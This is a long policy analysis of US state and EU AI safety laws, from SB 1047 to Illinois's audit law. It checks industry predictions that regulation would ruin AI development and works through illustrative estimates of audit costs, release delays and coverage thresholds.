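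The founders of more than 130 start-ups came closest to predicting ruin. They signed a letter from Y Combinator, an investor in young companies. The letter warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The word "could" makes the warning impossible to refute, and "California tech" includes far more than the few companies that train such expensive models.

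The large companies made more restrained claims, which could be true even if the industry kept growing. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

Meta also made a claim that an official could check. In a June 2024 letter, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, it objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for safety tests. That was largely true, but the bill let developers design their own tests, and the biggest developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models. That promise makes it hard for them to argue that testing is impossible, though they may reasonably fear being sued for doing it badly.

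In its letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) mainly argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate the most powerful models. It also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but it did not say that OpenAI would leave. News reports described the letter as a warning that companies would leave California. They based this on a sentence the letter quoted from Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, who saw a "real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

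Lofgren had some evidence. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she pointed out that Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the same point about Meta and Apple in a letter to Wiener on August 2. Companies do sometimes withhold products because of regulation, but Meta and Apple kept doing business in Europe, and both brought AI assistants to the EU in the spring of 2025.

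AI companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic objected that an early version would let the state sue a developer for negligence before any harm had happened. After the legislature changed this and other provisions, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training models large enough for the bill to cover, also supported it. Their support is useful evidence that a large developer could comply, but it doesn't show how the bill would have affected smaller ones.

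### Where critics misread the bill

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) checked the opponents' most common claims against the bill's text. One claim, made in a Y Combinator letter quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill did make developers submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

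Andreessen Horowitz gave a better version of this objection. It argued that executives would have to swear to judgments about very uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger, which would make the documents useless. The legislature replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties for lying.

Other critics complained that developers would have to prove that no use of a model could ever cause a catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full certainty, and the final version required only reasonable care.

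The complaint about the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", had more substance. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. An amendment in June had already exempted copies outside the developer's control, whether modified or not. But another clause still required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model", without that exception. Brookings therefore considers the text to have been ambiguous at the time. The legislature fixed this drafting problem in August with a few words.

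The most common misreading of the bill was that it would regulate ordinary start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that early-stage AI companies "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training. It also argued that the computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, so it was a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups.

That forecast can be checked even though the bill never became law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI had made one and xAI the other two. Epoch estimates these figures because many developers keep them secret, so the true number of models may be higher. Still, nearly two years after the letter, there was no sign of the many start-ups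 it had predicted. Andreessen Horowitz also worried about the bill's effect on companies that modify someone else's large model, but the final bill covered them only if they spent more than $10 million on the modification.

### Would moving have helped?

Y Combinator wrote that the bill would not cover developers outside California, "thus creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Wiener (2024) called this false in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, so a company could avoid it only by giving up its Californian customers.

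Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill contained no such condition. It argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so developers could avoid the bill by moving. This was a serious legal argument, though no court ever had to rule on it. The threat to leave depended on it, because a developer would have gained nothing by moving an office to Texas if Wiener was right, but might have escaped the bill by moving its research staff if Andreessen Horowitz was.

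Both sides also appealed to history. Wiener recalled that people in the technology business had said "everyone was going to leave California" over its 2018 privacy law, and they stayed. Andreessen Horowitz listed companies such as Tesla that had moved their headquarters out of the state. Neither argument is strong evidence, because one wrong prediction doesn't show how often such predictions are wrong, and companies may move for reasons other than regulation, such as taxes or housing prices.

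The misreadings don't mean the bill was light. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the penalty could have been 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If the computing power cost $100 million, a developer would have owed $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

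### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. The start-ups had instead complained that the bill covered too many developers. Newsom also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation but did not repeat the prediction that the bill would kill an industry.

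No developer ever had to comply with SB 1047, so the warnings about it aren't evidence for or against the industry. But one of them shows how easily people could have drawn the wrong conclusion if Newsom had signed the bill. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if it passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Andreessen Horowitz's campaign website also claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

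When Stoica spoke, three of the six leading open models already came from China. SB 1047 was vetoed, and Chinese models still overtook American ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 less than four months after the veto, and the best open models were Chinese by late 2026. If the bill had been in force, many people would have blamed it for the change.

### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended an approach based on transparency. Three states have since passed such laws, which apply mainly to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

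| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties January 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
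| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In July 2025 legislators amended SB 53, Wiener's second bill, to require outside audits from 2030. In an August 12 letter to Newsom, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group, said the audits would create an "unworkable compliance regime that would drive innovation out of California". The association also claimed in the letter that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, would "cripple" the state's AI industry. The legislature did not pass AB 1018 that year.

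California did pass SB 53, but without the audits. Legislators made other concessions too, which an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says were meant to address opponents' concerns. These included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the law. Because SB 53 doesn't require the audits, its results can't test what the trade group said about them.

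The remaining objections were about burden. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company might be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and that 15 days could be too short to investigate an incident. They also argued against exempting smaller developers, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Newsom's experts had made the same point, so it deserved an answer. But the start-ups had made the opposite complaint about SB 1047, and a legislator who hears both could ask each group what threshold it would accept.

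Even after the concessions, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", as quoted by Project Liberty (2025). The law requires little of start-ups. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has no duties unless it uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. A developer that does so must publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't have to publish a safety plan.

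Anthropic supported SB 53, saying the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" and that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic may have been right about both, but its support also fits the pattern of firms favoring rules they already meet.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it "neatly into alignment with California", according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement had also been dropped during negotiations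 that industry heavily influenced.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that from January 2028, large developers will have to pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, and then publish a redacted copy of the report. The trade association TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. In 2024, Meta had made much the same objection to safety tests. TechNet did not predict that any company would close or leave. Its narrower claim will be easy to test by having two auditors assess the same company and comparing their conclusions.

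OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The companies may have supported it partly because the audit it requires is limited. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass.

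In 2026, California adopted further laws, which the governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If auditors can use those standards in Illinois, they may address part of TechNet's objection.

### Delays in Europe

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, were due to take effect that same month.

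In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. They said complicated and overlapping rules were putting Europe's AI ambitions at risk. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would "throttle" the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe.

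That November the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, so the request for more time had some merit. As with the 1966 car standards, this was an argument only about the deadline.

The proposal did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so Kaplan's prediction can still be tested. A researcher could record how many days after its American release each leading model reaches European customers, and check whether the gap has grown since August 2025. The researcher would need to separate the effect of the AI Act from the effects of the GDPR and EU competition law, which companies have also blamed for holding products back.

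### One national law

Many companies say they mainly object to having different rules in every state. They want Congress to preempt state laws, or replace them with a single federal law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favored their approach to AI.

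The Trump administration also tried to limit state AI laws. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override state laws. Congress had not passed one when Illinois acted in July.

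The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is that complying with them all would be costly. So far the states have mostly copied one another, which makes the complaint weaker than it would be if their requirements were incompatible. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois will have done most of what California and New York require. California can also accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US market for AI, which gives developers a good reason to follow one set of procedures everywhere.

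In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly because it wanted federal rules. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told Illinois senators that OpenAI still preferred federal leadership but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks". This suggests that OpenAI objected in 2024 partly to what SB 1047 required, and not only to its being a state bill.

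### Companies that agree to audits

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly outside audit.

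Their agreement makes it harder to claim that audits are unworkable or would drive AI companies away. It doesn't disprove those claims, because a company can negotiate the scope of a voluntary audit and faces no fine for failing it. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

Altman and Brockman went further on November 30, 2026, when they proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Investors in smaller companies have reason to be suspicious of such proposals, since the companies that suggested an expensive safeguard may be the only ones that can afford it. McCune's warning about entrenching the biggest companies is more plausible here than for SB 53, which exempts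 most small developers.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw AI that far surpasses human abilities, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI.

An AI company that says this bill would end its work on superintelligence is correct. The bill is meant to end that work, just as China's rules on for-profit tutoring were meant to end that business. Whether to stop the work depends on how dangerous it is, which a forecast of the company's losses doesn't measure.

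The forecast does matter for the company's other products. The libertarian magazine Reason claimed in a headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". Checking this would require comparing the list of precursor traits with the models now on sale. If those models have the traits, the companies would lose most of their present revenue, and a prediction of ruin would be reasonable. If only future systems have them, the companies could keep selling their current models, but the pause would stop them from improving those models while foreign competitors caught up. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, and claims about the original bill may not apply to it.

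### Since January 2026

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the companies it covers have not shrunk or left the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco, and both released new leading models in November. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out the law, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding since SB 53 passed.

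These facts refute a prediction that any state safety law would end AI development in California, but they are weak evidence about stricter laws. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed and that the ones that passed mirror what the industry was already doing. A developer that already published a safety plan and tested its models had little to change in January. Concluding from its survival that strict rules are harmless would be like judging the limit on lead in pottery by the 280 potteries that had never used lead glaze.

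SB 53 may also apply to fewer models than its authors expected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some of the most advanced. Models below that threshold are exempt from the transparency reports the law requires for frontier models, though Anthropic publishes similar documents.

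Rapid growth could also mask some harm. If a rule had cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue, the company would still have grown about twelvefold in a year. Any start-ups that the law discouraged would not appear in these figures. The best way to look for them would be to compare how many companies close to the thresholds train large models in California and in states without such a law, but there may be too few of these companies for a reliable answer.

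More direct evidence about SB 53 is due from January 2027, when California's emergency office must start publishing yearly summaries of the critical incidents that developers report. From then, the state's technology department must also advise the legislature on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The first Illinois audits will test the requirement that the industry fought hardest, but they are at least a year further off.

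## Weighing such a claim about an AI safety requirement

Suppose a trade association tells a legislature that mandatory outside audits would destroy frontier AI development. This example is invented, but the Consumer Technology Association made a similar claim in 2025, when it said audits would drive innovation out of California. The Illinois law, which requires yearly audits from January 2028, is a suitable test case.

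The claim doesn't specify a date or whose work would end. Illinois and California use the same thresholds, 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in annual revenue, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies meet them. CSIS cites a list of very large models, which come from only two developers.

A testable version of the claim is that if the audits begin on schedule, at least half of the covered companies will stop training frontier models by the end of 2030, and that those companies would have continued without the law. Because the law covers so few companies, an official can examine each one instead of relying on industry averages.

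### How an audit could close a developer

Perhaps nobody could carry out the required audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors test one system for a few weeks and take most of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they spend months gathering their own evidence and checking whether the company follows its own procedures. The top two levels involve continuous monitoring, and only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither of the top two feasible yet, so a developer could truthfully say that it could not obey a law that required either one today.

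Illinois requires less. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. Vague safety plans will make the audit harder. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first safety framework, in which the company called its own risk thresholds "speculative". But an auditor can report that a commitment is too vague to check, which would embarrass the developer without shutting it down.

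There may also be too few auditors by 2028. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, said that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. But the paper on compliance reviews rates the large accounting firms low on AI expertise and the specialist firms that test AI models low on experience of compliance reviews. Legislators have already moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. If auditors are still scarce then, developers will have a good argument for another postponement, but not for the claim that audits would destroy them.

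A developer might instead fear that auditors would leak its secrets. If a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, got out, competitors could copy in a day what had cost the developer a fortune. This fear has some basis, since the same paper describes an Amazon insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and on monitored computers. Anthropic already lets outsiders certify its information security, so it evidently considers some access safe enough.

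The remaining ways an audit could close a developer are by costing too much, by delaying its models, or by helping competitors abroad.

### Hours, fees and computing power

The best-known official estimate of the work required by AI safety rules covers reporting, not auditing. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies notify it every quarter of training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and of very large computing clusters, then answer questions about safety tests and security. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that this would take "between zero and 15 companies" a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

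CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, replied that the estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said its members also thought the estimate too low, because each report would involve engineers, safety testers, business forecasters and lawyers. Neither group gave a figure of its own or predicted ruin. Both asked for less frequent reports.

The Chamber also read 333 hours as the most the department expected of any company. That figure is the lowest average consistent with the estimate, since the same 5,000 hours divided among only five companies would be 1,000 hours each. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, so nobody measured the true hours.

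For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours the Commerce Department's rule would take in its first year. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concludes from these and similar answers about California's privacy rules that official estimates are probably too low. But the answers are guesses, not measurements, and for the Commerce Department's rule, ChatGPT's was below the official figure and Grok's was only 14 percent above it.

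Rinehart also cites an executive at a cryptocurrency payments company, who put the yearly cost at $570,000 to $815,500. The executive probably multiplied the department's own 5,000 hours by two wage rates, since dividing the figures by 5,000 gives exactly $114 and $163.10 an hour. If so, the estimate is not independent, and it covers the whole industry, which comes to about $38,000 to $54,000 for each of 15 companies.

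Brundage and colleagues suggest auditors' fees of $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the top two, all "with very high uncertainty". Staff costs provide a rough check. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, the auditing institute Miles Brundage founded, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, $1 million pays for about two people for a year, which is plausible for an audit that takes several months.

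Brundage campaigns for audits, so he has a reason to make them look cheap. But the Chamber of Commerce, which has the opposite interest, put the cost of an AI audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to NTIA, a US government agency. The Chamber's estimate was not specific to frontier models, but it is close to the figure for the lowest level.

The table adds up the costs for one developer. The moderate audit takes as many staff hours as the Commerce Department expected from the entire industry, and the heavy audit takes four times as many. The $400 hourly rate is slightly above what Rinehart quotes for contract software engineers. The computing costs are assumptions, which an official could replace by asking what the developer spent on safety tests for its last model and how many of those tests an auditor would repeat.

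| | Light audit | Moderate audit | Heavy audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 1,140 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Staff time at $400 an hour | $0.5 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Auditor's fee | $0.6 million | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| Computing for tests | $0.2 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Total per year | $1.3 million | $4.5 million | $18 million |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
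| Share of $68 billion in revenue | 0.002% | 0.007% | 0.03% |

Illinois will also charge the covered developers the cost of administering the law. If that cost were $2 million a year, split equally, each developer would pay $250,000 if the law covered eight companies, or $1 million if it covered two.

### Who could not pay

OSHA looks more closely at a rule that costs an industry more than 1 percent of its revenue. For the smallest developer the law covers, with revenue of $500 million, that threshold is $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so its threshold is $680 million.

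The moderate audit is below the threshold for both developers. The heavy audit would exceed it for the smaller developer, though a 3.6 percent price increase would cover the cost if customers stayed. The heavy audit also corresponds to the levels of audit that nobody can yet perform.

Rinehart cites a government review that found enormous errors in paperwork estimates, in both directions. It is therefore more useful for an official to ask how large an error would change the answer than to decide whether 280 or 1,140 hours is closer to the truth. The estimated total cost of a moderate audit would have to be about 150 times too low to reach 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but only 11 percent too low to reach that share of the smaller developer's. The official should therefore ask the smaller developer for auditors' quotations, but could reject such a claim from Anthropic, if it made one,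 without them.

OSHA's other threshold, 10 percent of profit, doesn't work for a company that is losing money. Anthropic's securities filing shows an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Dividing a cost by a loss gives a negative number, which is always below 10 percent, so even a $1 billion cost would pass. Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, so the test would have stopped working between June and September, although the company's ability to pay for an audit had hardly changed.

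Cash is a better guide. A start-up with $400 million in the bank that spends $25 million a month more than it earns will run out of money in 16 months. A moderate audit would shorten that by about a week and a heavy one by about four weeks. The start-up would have to raise more money either way, so the official should ask whether the audit would stop investors from funding it. The Illinois law would exempt the start-up unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

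Fixed costs are a more serious problem for firms much smaller than these, as a dispute over the EU's AI Act showed. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that for a typical "high-risk" system costing €170,000, such as one that screens job applicants, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, estimated that a firm with sales of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 percent of its profit.

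The think tank's higher figure included the cost of setting up a whole quality-management system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's estimates replied that many firms already had such procedures and would pay much less. Frontier developers are in a similar position, because six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If they do, the Illinois law will account for only part of the cost in the table.

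### The price of delay

Delay could cost far more than the audit itself. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by a proportion *u*, and a rule postpones it by *d* days. The company loses roughly

*u* × *d* ÷ 365

of a year's revenue. If a model would add 10 percent and arrives six weeks late, the loss is about 1.2 percent, or $780 million for a company with Anthropic's revenue. That is more than 170 times the cost of a moderate audit. The formula overstates the loss if customers wait for the model and then buy more, and understates it if they switch to a competitor for good.

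The Illinois law shouldn't cause this kind of delay, because the audit is yearly and a developer doesn't have to complete one before releasing a model. Other proposals might, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made in June 2026. He called for regulation like that of the US aviation agency, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. If every release had to wait three months for a moderate audit, the same formula would give a loss of 2.5 percent of a year's revenue per model. A trade association that objects to "audits" should say whether it means a yearly check or an approval before release.

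Anthropic recently voluntarily postponed pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced it on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that the delay was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

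*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure, estimating that the pause will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Both views can be right. The next model may reach customers six weeks late, which matters to Anthropic, but its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so AI progress as a whole hardly slows.

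Delays that recur with every model have a larger effect. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that if this wait continued, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. It estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei has proposed as a legal requirement would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses how uncertain these figures are. He also wants a much longer slowdown, which gives him some reason to regard small measures as weak.

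A developer that says a six-week delay would ruin it should explain why Anthropic accepted one voluntarily. It could have a good answer, because Anthropic chose when to pause and is one of the leading companies, while a smaller developer might have promised investors a model by a certain month.

### Competitors abroad

The trade association could accept all these figures and still argue that Chinese developers would win. It would need to say whether "win" means selling more or building the most capable models first.

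A difference in costs could hardly decide either. If eight American companies each paid $4.5 million a year, the total would be $36 million, which Anthropic takes in every five hours. Foreign developers that serve customers in Illinois might have to pay for audits too, although a state would struggle to enforce that against a company in Beijing or to stop people from downloading its models.

Time matters more. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A three-day delay would use up less than 2 percent of a six-month lead, while a two-month delay would use up a third. The argument about China is therefore weak against a yearly audit and much stronger against a long wait that applies to every American model but no Chinese ones.

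Amodei still favors such a wait. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts the lead is long enough, because he thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years. He concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China, so the same worry about competitors leads him to ask for more restrictions on AI development.

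If Chinese models pull ahead after 2028, that alone won't show that audits were the cause, because Chinese open models already overtook American ones after California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

### Comparing the two mistakes

On this evidence, the claim that the Illinois audits would end frontier AI development is very probably false. An official might still consider excusing developers from them for a year, in case the claim is true. The formula from the dispute over exhaust limits applies here too. If *p* is the probability that the audits would be ruinous, *R* the harm from wrongly insisting on them and *G* the harm from wrongly excusing developers, the official should insist only if

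*p* < *G* ÷ (*R* + *G*).

*G* depends on how much good the audits would do. The Illinois law is meant to prevent catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion is 1 percent a year without audits and 0.9 percent with them. Excusing developers from audits for a year would then do $100 million of expected harm.

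If the audits were ruinous and nobody could reverse the damage, *R* might be $500 billion. The official should then insist only if the probability of ruin is below 0.02 percent. But developers would not all close at once, and a legislature can suspend a requirement that is going badly. If the legislature acted soon enough to limit the harm to $1 billion, the official could insist as long as the probability of ruin was below about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that being able to suspend the requirement in time can matter more than the exact probability of ruin.

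People who worry about catastrophic risk would object to the figure of $100 billion. They argue that deaths, unlike a bad law, can't be reversed, and that people might never regain control of an escaped AI system. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, *G* rises to $10 billion, and the official should insist on audits unless ruin is more than 90 percent likely. A critic can fairly reply that, by this reasoning, a large enough catastrophe would justify almost any rule, even one that did very little to prevent it. Supporters of audits therefore need evidence that audits work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lightest audits would not detect deliberate concealment.

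Lost benefits can be irreversible too. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, each week of delay means about 1,900 more deaths, which repealing the rule later can't reverse. This is a strong argument against a requirement that delays research or the release of useful models. It is a weak argument against the Illinois audit, which delays neither unless the audit work takes enough researchers away from their projects to slow those projects down.

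### Thresholds

Some requirements would be affordable for most developers and ruinous for a few, so it matters which developers the law covers. A threshold based on computing power is meant to identify dangerous models, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A company that always stays below that number is exempt from the Illinois audit, however capable its models are and however much it earns.

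The EU applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models from 10²⁵ calculations. CSIS reports that in May 2026 around fifteen models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ and three were above 10²⁶, so the lower threshold covers about six times as many. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose ways to deal with smaller developers, but only the legislature could have extended the law to them. The EU's approach is faster, but California's would have given companies more certainty about whether the law applied to them.

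A revenue threshold protects companies that can't pay, but it creates what Brookings calls a "regulatory cliff". A developer whose sales pass $500 million would have to pay $4.5 million for a moderate audit. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would need another $22.5 million in sales to earn that back. A developer with sales of $499 million might therefore delay a contract until January to stay below the threshold. A legislature could avoid this by having the state pay most of the audit fee for companies just above the threshold, and less as revenue grows.

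Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a start-up with no sales can train a very powerful model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that this could cover a different group of companies. A developer that has spent $100 million on training can probably afford a $4.5 million audit, even if it has never sold anything.

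### Phase-in, waivers and a review date

Auditors have little experience with frontier models, so it makes sense to begin with the companies best able to withstand auditors' mistakes. The EPA took a similar approach in 1973, when it phased in catalytic converters, starting with California. If the two or three largest developers had audits a year before the rest, smaller ones would face better-trained auditors and perhaps lower fees. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one. Doing an internal review first and assigning one employee to deal with the auditors would also save time, according to the paper on compliance reviews.

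The Illinois law gives a newly covered developer at least 90 days before the audit requirement applies. That may be enough time to hire an auditor, but not if every auditor is busy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models excuses a company from an outside evaluation if it can't find suitable experts. An official who grants such a waiver should ask for proof, such as letters from auditors declining the work.

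A developer that says it can't afford the audit should show the official, in confidence, its bank balance, its monthly losses, quotations from auditors and the hours its staff spent on its last safety report. If these support the claim, the official could allow it a light audit instead of a moderate one for a year, which would save it about $3 million based on the figures in the table. Excusing it from any audit would be riskier, because a company short of money may also be cutting back on safety.

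Both sides should put their predictions on record before the vote. The table gives invented examples.

| | Trade association | Bill's sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per company in 2028 | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Auditor's fee in 2028 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Releases postponed because of the audit, by end of 2029 | At least five | None |
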